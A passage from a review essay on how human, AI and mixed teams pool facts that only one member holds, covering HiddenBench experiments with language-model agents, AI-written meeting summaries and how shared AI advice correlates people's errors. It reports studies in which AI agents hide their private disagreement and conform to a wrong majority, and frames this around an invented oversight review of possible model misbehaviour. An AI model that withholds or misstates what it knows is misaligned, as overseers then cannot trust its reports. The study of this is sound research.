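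The agents could not read ordinary language, so the researchers coded each message by hand as a strong or weak "yes" or "no" about a suspect. Each agent kept one estimate of what its own person believed, starting from that person's two clues. It kept another for every teammate in contact with its person, starting with all five suspects equally likely. Each message then changed the estimate for whoever had sent it. If the agent thought that a teammate gave a suspect probability *p*, and the message had weight *w*, then

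new probability ∝ *p* × *w*^(−ln *p*),

where the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that the five probabilities add up to one. Suppose a teammate writes that it might be suspect four. A weak "yes" had a weight of 1.95 in the best-performing version, so the estimate for suspect four goes from 20% to 42%. If the teammate says it again, the estimate goes to 57%, a smaller rise, because the message was less surprising. To reach its own answer, the agent multiplied together its estimates for its person and the teammates, giving the teammates slightly less weight.

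The agent could then send each teammate one message. It chose the message that would bring its estimate of that teammate's beliefs closest to its estimate of its own person's beliefs, and sent nothing if no message would help.

| Who answered | Named the right culprit |
|---|---|
| The people in the original experiment | 66.2% |
| Agents that saw the same messages as the people | 77.2% |
| Agents that could also pass on a random message | 79.0% |
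| Agents that could also pass on a chosen message | 82.1% |

Of the 16-percentage-point improvement, 11 points came before the agents sent anything, because they made better use of the same messages people saw. People did worse when they had more teammates to listen to, whereas the agents did best with the most teammates. People also gave too little weight to vague clues and to clues that ruled a suspect out. Choosing the right message for each teammate added three points over choosing one at random.

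These figures somewhat overstate the agents' accuracy, because Westby and Riedl chose the weights that worked best on the same 29 teams. With weights chosen to match people's answers instead, the agents were right 72.8% of the time. More importantly, no one received the agents' messages. The 82.1% is how often the agents would have been right, and people who discount what their colleagues tell them might discount an agent's message too.

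The agents also had an easier job than an AI in a meeting would have. They chose from messages their person had already sent or received, so they passed stated clues to people who hadn't seen them. That is useful when messages pass along a chain, but in the invented review everyone hears everything that is said, and the problem is that the security analyst hasn't mentioned the extra password. Westby and Riedl did not simulate agents that prompt people to reveal facts they have kept to themselves.

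## Whether AI agents volunteer what only they know

In the pilot experiment by Zercher and colleagues, people got the AI's facts by typing questions and reading the answers aloud. A team that doesn't know what its AI has read may never ask the right question, so it matters whether the AI would mention a fact only it has without being asked. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from groups of only AI agents. These agents often leave out facts that only they have, but they do much better when a procedure makes each of them state facts before anyone decides.

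### The evacuation task

The main results come from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, in which Li, Naito and Shirado ran 15 language models on HiddenBench's 65 tasks. Each group was three or four copies of the same model. The agents in a group had some facts in common, and each had about one fact that the others didn't. They weren't told that their information differed. They voted, talked for several rounds and voted again. After discussion, 30.1% of votes were right, compared with 80.7% when a single agent had every fact.

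In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails there. North Hill looks like the worst choice based on these shared facts.

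| Agent | Unshared fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

North Hill is the right answer because its driveway is still open and the other two routes are unsafe. But the unshared facts are useful only in pairs. The river matters because of the dam, and the truck matters because of the fire. An agent that knows only about the truck has no obvious reason to mention it, and a group that combines only one pair will rule out one wrong town but may still choose the other. The invented incident review is easier in this respect because each unshared fact there is evidence against operator error on its own.

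Li and colleagues also gave this task and two others to 24 groups of four people, who had up to 15 minutes to chat and earned money for a correct answer.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The people closed 54% of the gap between their starting point and what they could do with every fact, while the agents closed 31%. The people therefore pooled information better, even though a single agent did better than a single person when each had all the facts. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they were instructed to keep each message to one or two sentences.

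Models that could solve the tasks alone were not necessarily good at pooling information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the full benchmark, with 67% of answers right after discussion and 98% when it had every fact. GPT-5, set to do minimal reasoning, had the largest gap between the two scores, 75 percentage points. The smallest version of GPT-5 gained nothing from discussion.

### Which step fails

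Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share their facts or failed to use them. In one version, software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised the others' messages after each round.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
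| Extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| First message contains every fact | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts were shared, the agents nearly always used them correctly. Faulmüller and colleagues found almost the reverse in people, most of whom kept a wrong first preference even with every fact in front of them. Some of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A bridge that is about to flood rules out West City however good its hotels are, whereas people can give a professor's rule about interruptions a lot of weight or a little. Forced disclosure might help an AI panel less when it has to decide whether a system is safe enough.

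Telling agents to share information worked much less well than making them share it. On the evacuation task and two companion tasks, asking GPT-4.1 agents to be cooperative left their scores at 20% to 24%. Telling them that others might have different information raised this to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%, still far below the 73% they scored when they had every fact.

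More discussion did not solve the problem either. Accuracy rose from 11% with five rounds to 23% with 15, then fell to 13% with 20, though with only three tasks the fall could easily be chance. Accuracy also fell as groups grew, from 51% in groups of three to 32% in groups of four and 2% in groups of seven. A decline was to be expected, because each extra agent brought another fact that the group needed, though Li and colleagues take it as a warning against adding agents. Even so, if seven agents were each 80% likely to state their fact, all seven facts would come out 21% of the time. The 2% result is much lower, but it rests on only five tasks, which were not the ones the smaller groups had.

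Instructing one agent in four to argue against the rest helped some models and hurt others. It raised accuracy from 23% to 49% with GPT-4.1 agents but cut it from 89% to 31% with Gemini 2.5 Flash agents.

### Exchange first, decide afterwards

The procedure in the table's third row has two stages. In the exchange stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason the leading option might be wrong. In the decision stage, each agent sums up the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, then votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 went from 4% to 80%, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, went from 4% to 74%.

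These gains are probably somewhat smaller than they look. In ordinary discussion across the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored about 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55%, far above their results on these 18 tasks. Either these tasks were unusually hard or the groups discussed them under different conditions. Measured from 34%, GPT-4.1's improvement would be 46 points instead of 76, still one of the largest effects of any procedure in this field.

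The tasks also suit the procedure because a HiddenBench agent has only about five facts, one of them unshared. An agent that states two new facts in each of two rounds will have stated four of the five, so even if it picked at random, it would mention the unshared one 80% of the time. An AI that has read 4,000 lines of server logs can't state most of them, so it has to judge which lines the others need.

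### Models from 2026

The models in those tests date from 2025, but the available newer results show much the same gap. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) ran HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its extended reasoning turned off. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Model | Group's answer right after ordinary discussion | Right with every fact |
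|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% |

There seem to be no published HiddenBench scores for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the strongest current models may do better than this. The results so far give no reason to assume that they do, since these two DeepSeek models already solve nearly every task when they have all the facts.

Imel and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussions for unshared facts and found only 1.7% of them stated in full. Their search matched exact wording, so it missed any fact that an agent paraphrased. But paraphrases can't have conveyed much of the missing information, because the same model chose correctly only 26% of the time when it read the complete transcript. With no notes, it was right 36% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. Reading the transcript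 lowered its accuracy, presumably because the transcript was full of shared facts and recommendations that favored a wrong option.

When Imel and colleagues told agents to state their concrete observations before recommending anything, the share of correct decisions made from the transcript rose from 31% to 56% with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. With Qwen2.5-7B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, it rose from 30% to 36%, which could be chance. Asking only for a full and careful reply made no clear difference with either model, but the agents were still told to be brief.

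Mansuri and colleagues tested whether agents see the right answer and hide it. They ran nine models on hidden-profile tasks and also asked each agent privately for its answer in every round. Instructions to value cohesion made agents hide disagreement more often, and groups then gained less from talking. In a further test with four models, the researchers made agents state their private answers to the group. This helped GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. It did not help the other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, because they had come to agree with the wrong majority and were already stating their private answers.

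An oversight team may therefore learn little by asking a newer model for its honest opinion, because the model may agree with the majority without mentioning the fact in its files that would change everyone's mind. Mansuri and colleagues also found that turning off a model's reasoning increased the gain from discussion, because the agents then held on to their own answers more. It would be rash to weaken a model because of this surprising result, but it suggests that more reasoning doesn't fix the problem.

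### Steering the discussion turn by turn

Consilience, the method that gives Babu and colleagues' paper its name, replaces a fixed speaking order with a controller. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how uncertain and divided the group is, whether the latest message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. It then chooses among four requests:

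- challenge the leading option
- explain a disagreement
- give one new fact
- add a concise piece of evidence for or against an option

Requests to challenge or explain go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests for facts go to whoever has spoken least.

Averaged over 15 models on all 65 tasks, groups answered 28.5% correctly in ordinary discussion and 84.3% under a controller with fixed rules. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the controller raised accuracy from 43% to 100%. The controlled groups also did better than agents that had every fact, which averaged 73.1%, though those agents voted without discussion.

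The size of the gain isn't in doubt, but some of it may come from the way Consilience labels facts and not from its controller. Its instructions to each agent list the shared facts under one heading and the unshared facts under another, which marks them as visible only to that agent. In the original HiddenBench, agents have to work out which facts only they hold, and Li and colleagues argue that they fail to do this. An experiment that kept the labels but replaced the controller with a plain speaking order would separate the two effects.

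Tests that removed parts of the controller also suggest that most of its benefit comes from getting agents to state facts. Performance fell by 4.6 points on average without the request for concise evidence from the quietest agent, and by 3.8 without the request for a new fact. It fell by only 1.2 without the challenge to the leading option.

Babu and colleagues also offer a version with a statistical guarantee. With a probability chosen in advance, the controller's proposed request will score nearly as high as the best alternative on the system's own measure of how the discussion is going. The guarantee does not cover whether the group's answer is right.

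If the labels do matter, they would be easy to copy. A company that gives the system logs only to its AI can say in the AI's instructions that nobody else has them.

### Why exchanging conclusions is not exchanging facts

Many teams ask each member, human or AI, for a verdict and a level of confidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows how this can lose everything the members know. In its example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Both connectors are equally likely to have been ordered, and equally likely to have been delivered. If the team is asked whether the customer got the right one, each agent alone can only give even odds, though their two facts together would answer the question.

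Suppose the customer ordered connector type A. The agent that knows this also knows that the delivery was equally likely to be A or B, so it reports a 50% chance of a match. The other agent, which knows only the type delivered, also reports 50%. Both reports are correct, but they don't help determine whether the delivery matches the order, because each agent would have reported 50% for either type. If the agents had shared the connector types instead, they would have known whether the two matched.

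Conclusions can be enough in other cases. Suppose that in the invented incident review each fact doubles the odds of the explanation it favours, and that the two explanations start out level. The three shared facts make the odds 8 to 1 for operator error. Each investigator has one fact on the other side, so each arrives at 4 to 1, or 80%. Averaging their views gives 80% for operator error. But the shared facts have now influenced all four opinions, and it is possible to correct for that. If *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the members' odds and *s* is the odds on the shared facts alone, then

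combined odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ) / *s*^(*n* − 1).

Here that is 4⁴ / 8³ = 256 / 512, or 1 to 2, so the evidence favours model misbehaviour by 2 to 1, as someone with all seven facts would have calculated. The correction works only if the facts bear on the question independently and someone can say what the shared facts imply by themselves. It can't help with the connectors or with the evacuation task, where a rising river means little to someone who doesn't know about the dam.

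Chu and Shen tested both situations. In the first, three agents each had a separate sensor reading about the same machine. Software that combined their probabilities in this way got the exact answer for every pattern of readings, with both Qwen3.5 models tested. In the second, two agents had to decide whether a product met an order's requirements. Combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

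They call this first requirement sufficiency, meaning that the type of message must be able to carry what the decision needs. The other two requirements are that the sender picks out the relevant facts (selection) and that the receiver uses them correctly (utilization).

In the selection test, one agent had a manual with 16 or 64 error codes, another knew which code had come up, and messages had to be very short. The final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases when the agent with the manual sent entries without knowing the code, and in all 100 when the other agent first told it the code. Requesting the entry first had no advantage when software could compress the whole manual into one short message. The advantage also depended on the request including the code. A small Google model left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges, and did no better than when it sent entries blindly.

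An investigator could use the same approach with an AI that has read the logs. Asking "Did the agent do anything that its task didn't require?" could help the AI pick out the extra password from thousands of lines. But an investigator who is sure the operator was at fault may not think to ask.

Chu and Shen tested utilization by giving agents a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compressed form. The larger Qwen model answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had more room to reason. Utilization failures seem to become less common as models improve. They were already rare in HiddenBench, where agents that received every fact nearly always chose correctly and the groups failed at selection instead.

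### Whether a summary keeps a fact mentioned once

Even if someone mentions an unshared fact, it can be lost when an AI condenses the meeting for whoever makes the decision. Imel and colleagues tested this by scripting HiddenBench discussions so that agents stated every fact they had. They then cut the record to about 60% of its length and had the same model decide from what was left.

| What the shortened record kept | Unshared facts kept | Shared facts kept | Right, Qwen2.5-7B | Right, Llama-3.1-8B |
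|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in order of first mention | 26% | 86% | 22% | 26% |
| Facts picked at random | 52–54% | 57–58% | 42% | 43% |
| An AI-written summary | Not measured | Not measured | 51% | 59% |
| Facts that the fewest agents stated | 98% | 12% | 88% | 88% |

Keeping facts in the order they were mentioned worked badly because the first speaker listed all the shared facts and used up the space. The AI writing the summary was told to keep every distinct piece of evidence. With the whole list of facts, the two models were right about 70% and 62% of the time, so summarising made Qwen's decisions much less accurate and Llama's only slightly less. Imel and colleagues could not count which facts the summaries kept, because the summaries reworded them. It is therefore still unknown how often an AI summary drops a fact that one person mentioned once. Both models are also small and old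 by current standards.

In HiddenBench the unshared facts always help and the shared ones always mislead, so any method that favours unshared facts will look good. That includes the easy rule the bottom row suggests, which is to keep whatever the fewest people said. Imel and colleagues built a second set of tasks in which they could make the shared facts helpful and the unshared ones misleading. In one, a hospital chooses a supplier of scanners. One supplier has a spotless electrical safety record, but last year customers who needed urgent repairs waited nine days for a response. Both facts are true and relevant, but one favours the supplier and the other counts against it. The researchers kept the wording of all 12 facts fixed and changed only which ones every agent had.

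Keeping the rarest facts led to 97% correct decisions in the hidden-profile arrangement, where the helpful facts were unshared and the misleading ones were shared. In the opposite arrangement, it led to about 20%. Across all arrangements, it did no better than picking facts at random. Keeping only relevant facts didn't filter out misleading ones, because those are relevant too. In the hidden-profile arrangement, even a perfect relevance filter did 23 to 31 points worse than keeping the rarest facts.

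A fact that only one investigator knows may be misleading, and a team that gives special weight to unshared facts could go wrong. Hidden-profile experiments seldom test for this error. It is safer for a team to record every fact and then weigh them all.

Each line of the record began with labels for the agents who had stated the fact, and the models were biased toward facts with more labels, which looks like social validation. Removing the labels in the hidden-profile arrangement raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 73% to 97%, with every fact still in the record. Qwen, however, scored 11 points lower without the labels when the helpful facts were the shared ones. Still, a team that has an AI read its minutes should probably leave out how many people confirmed each fact, unless those people learned it independently.

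A group of agents can answer correctly without ending up with an accurate account of the facts. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical cases and disaster reports among agents, then scored both the group's answer and its final account of the facts. Even when all the information was reliable, dividing it lowered the account's score by about 34%, but the answer's score by only 7% to 12%. Most questions needed only some of the facts, so the groups could lose the rest and still answer correctly. Losing those facts is serious in an incident investigation, because other people will use the findings to decide what to repair.

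### From AI groups to mixed teams

For a team with one AI and several people, the results bear most directly on how the AI behaves. A HiddenBench agent has a fact that nobody else has, ordinary instructions and no hint that the others lack it. An AI that joins an incident review with its own set of logs is in the same position. The HiddenBench instructions also describe the other members' messages as coming from "other people", so the agents' silence can't easily be explained by their knowing that they were talking to copies of themselves.

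The accuracy figures for all-AI teams don't carry over to mixed teams. When every member is the same model, they tend to overlook the same things, and none of them asks the question that would bring out the missing fact. People might ask it, as many of Zercher and colleagues' teams did when they requested the AI's whole list. But AI agents accepted nearly every fact that reached them, whereas people tend to doubt facts that only an AI has. Forced disclosure could therefore work almost perfectly among AI agents but only moderately in a mixed team.

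The nearest evidence about an AI working with a person comes from *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined real conversations between programmers and AI coding agents, and judged that about 47% of the programmers' instructions were incomplete or wrong for their goals. The agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In one of the paper's examples, a user sees an error about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it, but the package is already installed and the program is running in a different environment. An agent that only follows the instruction leaves the error in place, although it could have found out what the user didn't know.

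Ruan and colleagues then built 390 test cases of this kind. Models gave better solutions when instructed to work out what the user believed and use that in their answer. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 13 points on average. Another AI scored the solutions, but its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agents also did somewhat better when told that others might have different information.

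None of these experiments measures how often a single AI in a group of people volunteers a fact that only it has. This would be easy to measure with Zercher and colleagues' task and a current model. Some teams would get an AI with ordinary instructions, some an AI that is told which facts only it has, and some an AI that must list its facts before the discussion starts.

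## Whether people still use what only they know after an AI has answered

An investigator who knows something the AI doesn't can correct its answer, provided she still gives her own fact its proper weight after reading that answer. In the most direct test of this, people used their own knowledge to overrule an AI, but they used it less when they could read the AI's reasoning. That experiment studied individuals. The effect on a whole team reading the same answer is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from votes and simulations, not from discussions in which someone counted the facts people mentioned.

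### A rating that the AI didn't have

Chen, Gao and Liang had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula with weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 determined who should be hired, so personality fit mattered most. Participants never saw the formula. They and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to work out what mattered from ten past decisions.

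For 20 candidates, people saw only education and experience, as the AI did. For another 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. For each candidate, people made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents for each correct one. Some people saw only the recommendation. Others also saw either one paragraph of reasoning or three paragraphs that gave different reasons for the same recommendation.

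Take a candidate rated 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for personality fit. Suppose a candidate is worth hiring if the weighted ratings come out above those of someone with 3 for everything. (That threshold is an assumption for illustration.) From the two ratings it has, the AI gets

1 × (4 − 3) + 1.2 × (4 − 3) = +2.2,

so it recommends hiring. The manager, who has all three, should get

2.2 + 1.5 × (1 − 3) = −0.8,

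and turn the candidate down. If the personality rating were 2, the total would be +0.7 and the AI would be right after all. The manager therefore can't just overrule the AI whenever the fit is poor, but has to judge how much the extra rating should count.

| | No reasoning shown | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
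| Agreed with the AI when people had the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy with the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People used what only they knew. Even those who read three paragraphs of reasoning became 15 points more accurate once they had the extra rating. But they gained 3.2 points less than people who saw no reasoning, a loss of about a sixth of the benefit. This difference amounts to less than one decision per person over 20 candidates.

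Some of that loss may come from how Chen and colleagues measured it. The rise in accuracy depends on people's starting accuracy, and seeing the reasoning had already made them slightly more accurate when they and the AI had the same ratings. This explains the agreement rates less easily. Showing the reasoning raised agreement with the AI by one or two points when the AI had all the information people had, but by about four points when people knew it was missing the most important rating.

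By a rough estimate, people should have disagreed with the AI 25% of the time. That is how often the third rating would reverse the AI's recommendation if every combination of ratings were equally common and the AI weighed its two ratings perfectly. People who saw no reasoning disagreed 23% of the time, and those who saw some reasoning disagreed 18% or 19% of the time. The real mix of candidates may have been different, and the AI had only ten examples to learn from, but the comparison suggests that the reasoning made people too reluctant to disagree.

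A one-paragraph AI answer raised agreement about as much as a three-paragraph one, so a company probably can't solve the problem by asking its AI to be brief. Chen and colleagues point out that experts might behave differently from the online participants. A security analyst may trust her own knowledge more, or may find an AI more convincing when it uses the jargon of her field.

### How people combine their own facts with advice

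People may go wrong because they give advice about the same weight every time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice-weighting. A person's final estimate is

*w* × (the algorithm's estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (the person's own estimate),

and *w* stays the same whether or not the person knows something that the algorithm doesn't.

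Suppose a shop manager always averages her own sales estimate with a forecasting program's. The program predicts 100 sales of one product, but the manager knows that a school has just ordered 60 more, so she estimates 160. The average is 130, which is 30 too low. For another product she has no special knowledge and guesses 80, while the program correctly predicts 100. The average is 90, which is 10 too low. By always averaging, she relies on the program too much when she has extra information and too little when she has none.

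Balakrishnan and colleagues found this habit when people predicted demand for 20 products, and estimated that it raised their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to start from the algorithm's prediction and change it only to account for their private information reduced errors by 34%.

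The participants in Chen and colleagues' study all knew which rating the AI lacked, and they agreed with the AI less once they had that rating. Telling a team what information its AI lacks is therefore worthwhile, though reading the AI's reasoning can undo part of the benefit.

People can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines an AI's recommendation with private information. In the model, the AI helps to the extent that it adds something the person didn't know, but it can do harm if the person overlooks how much of the AI's information they already have.

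In the invented incident review, each fact again doubles the odds of the explanation it favours. The security analyst therefore arrives at 4 to 1 for operator error, while an AI that has read only the three shared facts reports 8 to 1. The analyst already knows everything the AI knows, so she should stay at 4 to 1. If she mistakenly treats its report as independent evidence, she multiplies the two odds and gets 32 to 1, which raises her confidence in the wrong explanation from 80% to 97%.

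*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they overrated the accuracy of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

For an oversight team, the drop in effort may be the more serious problem. An investigator who has just read a confident verdict may stop going through the logs and never find the extra password. Hidden-profile experiments can't detect this loss because the experimenter gives participants their facts, so they don't have to look for them.

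### Measuring what people leave unused

A person may agree with an AI because she has ignored her own facts, or because she has considered them and the AI is still right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a way to tell these apart over many cases. They reason that if people use a piece of information, it should show up in their decisions. The value they have left unused is therefore

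*R*(decisions and information) − *R*(decisions alone),

where *R* is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how each of these relates to the truth.

Suppose a panel has made 100 release decisions. An ideal analyst who sees only the panel's decisions can get 80 right, and one who also sees the test lead's private notes can get 90 right. The notes therefore contain information that the panel didn't use and that would make ten more decisions correct. If the notes don't help the analyst, either the notes are irrelevant or the panel has already used them fully.

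Guo and colleagues applied the measure to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were real or deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the information. People's own judgements contained about 15%, rising to about 30% after they saw the AI's predictions. That is still less than half of the value in those predictions, so in this case the information people left unused was the AI's rather than their own.

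The measure requires many cases with known answers, so a company could apply it to hundreds of past alerts but not to a single database deletion. The measure could also show whether a panel uses its specialists' facts less after it starts consulting an AI, if someone recorded those facts at the time.

Guo and colleagues also used the idea to write better explanations. They had 421 people estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. When people used the AI that could add more to their own judgement, their average error fell by 6.0 percentage points with no explanation and by 5.9 with a standard one, which listed how much each feature of the house had moved the estimate. It fell by 6.9 points when the standard explanation also highlighted the features that gave the AI something to add. The explanation may have helped here because it showed people where the AI could add to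 their judgement, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants read an argument for a verdict, but the two tasks are too different to be sure.

The deepfake result fits a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). As *Humanwashing* (2026) summarises it, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than people and increased it where the AI wasn't.

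That is a strict standard, because a person who improves a lot with an AI's help can still do worse than the AI alone. The result also averages over many kinds of task and doesn't separate cases where people had private facts from cases where they didn't. If a review panel's AI has an incomplete record, the AI's own accuracy may be a poor guide to what the panel could achieve.

### When everyone has the same AI answer

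Suppose all four investigators ask the same AI about the incident the evening before they meet, and each arrives with the same verdict and reasons. The AI's answer is now information they all share, so they can confirm it for one another in the meeting. They may sound like four sources who agree, although their conclusion came from only one.

Counting the AI's answer as new evidence can mislead even a team that mentions every fact. In the invented review, all seven facts together give odds of 2 to 1 for model misbehaviour. If the team then adds the AI's 8 to 1 for operator error, it counts the three shared facts twice and wrongly arrives at 4 to 1 for operator error.

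A shared source also makes people's mistakes coincide. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works well when each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. An AI can make each voter more accurate while making their errors more correlated. Suppose each person alone is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent until people start copying the AI.

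| | Nobody copies the AI | Each person copies it half the time | Everybody copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person is right | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| A majority of five is right | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| A majority of nine is right | 90% | 83% | 80% |

As people copy the AI's answer more often, each person becomes more accurate but the group becomes less accurate. When people don't copy, the others usually outvote one person's mistake. A group of nine who all copy the AI is no more accurate than the AI alone. A company that measured only individual reviewers' accuracy would conclude that the AI had helped.

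In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found in experiments with human participants that AI advice made people more accurate individually, but also made their answers more alike and reduced how much they knew that the AI didn't. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people who had received AI advice did far worse than groups without an AI. Personalizing the advice helped individuals and also worked well in the simulated groups.

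The simulation combined separate answers, so panel members couldn't share facts or be persuaded by them. It is good evidence that a shared adviser can hurt a panel that votes without talking. A panel that talks might recover some of the loss, or might lose more if its members keep repeating the AI's reasons to one another.

Giving advice less often may preserve more of what people know. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) compared constant advice with a system that advised people only when it estimated that the algorithm would be more accurate than their initial prediction, which was about a third of cases. Under constant advice, patterns unique to human risk assessments almost completely disappeared. The paper reports that selective advice preserved them, and that people responded more strongly to the advice they did get.

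Using several AIs may not restore much independence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. When *n* forecasts have errors of equal size and an average correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. Here that is 3 / 2.54, so consulting all three was worth little more than consulting 1.2 independent models.

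The correlation overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who sensibly give an event a 60% chance will have the same error if it doesn't happen. The models are also old now. Still, an oversight team shouldn't treat agreement among three AIs as three separate confirmations, especially if all three were given the same incomplete record.

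Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, people's forecasts moved towards the AI's, but no more than one would expect from people learning about the events. This is weak evidence that AI errors don't spread to people, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

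Other evidence suggests that AI can make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people diagnosed cancer cases. Those who had AI help with the first 15 cases and none with the next 15 made fewer mistakes in common on the later cases than people who had never had help (common-error scores of 18.4 and 31.9). They seem to have learned from the AI without all learning the same mistakes. But the researchers measured this after taking the AI away, so it doesn't show how alike people's errors are while they are all reading the same answer.

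An AI can also add diversity to a group if it answers separately. According to Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's result, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. The study used only written cases. The benefit depends on those differences, so a company could lose it by showing everyone the AI's diagnosis before they form their own.

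The hybrid confirmation tree is designed to keep the answers separate. A person and an AI decide independently, and if they agree, the decision stands. Otherwise a majority vote settles it. This helps when the person and the AI make independent errors, but it would fail in the invented review. An investigator who knows three facts for operator error and one against would agree with an AI that had read the same three facts, and the procedure would end before anyone asked the other three investigators what they know.

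### Whether people then mention fewer of their own facts

None of the experiments described above measured whether an AI answer shared by the whole team makes people mention fewer unshared facts. The conclusion that it does rests on several plausible steps: people who read an AI's reasoning give their own knowledge less weight, people seldom mention facts they consider unimportant, and a group that agrees from the start tends to stop talking early.

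An AI answer could also increase the total number of facts the team hears while making shared-information bias look worse. Suppose each of the four investigators has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. If the AI has read the access logs and tells everyone about the extra password, the chance that somebody mentions the password rises from 30% to 76%. The chance for each of the other three unshared facts stays at 30%, unless the AI's answer makes people less likely to mention them.

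The closest available evidence is the pilot experiment by Zercher and colleagues, which found no sign that people mentioned fewer of the facts that only they held when their team had an AI with a partial record. But those teams questioned the AI together during the meeting and often doubted the facts that only it had. People who had each read a persuasive AI answer beforehand might behave differently.

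Two recent experiments on AI teammates leave the question open because neither gave people different facts to pool. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into teams of three, some of which included one or two AI members. Nobody told them that a teammate might be an AI. The teams ranked survival items, discussed an ethical dilemma or invented a film plot. AI members instructed to challenge the others lowered the rated quality of discussion and made people feel less safe taking risks in the team. Supportive AI members improved the discussion without changing how safe people felt.

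The safety questionnaire included a question about whether members could bring up problems and tough issues. An AI that challenges people might therefore make a junior investigator less willing to mention an awkward fact, which is a reason to be cautious about using an AI as a devil's advocate. But Yan and colleagues measured how people felt and how raters judged the discussion, not whether anyone withheld a fact.

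Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how groups of 24 settle on a description of an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, members worked in random pairs, described the shape separately and then saw their partner's description. They varied how many members were AI agents and measured how similar the descriptions were at the end.

| AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
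|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

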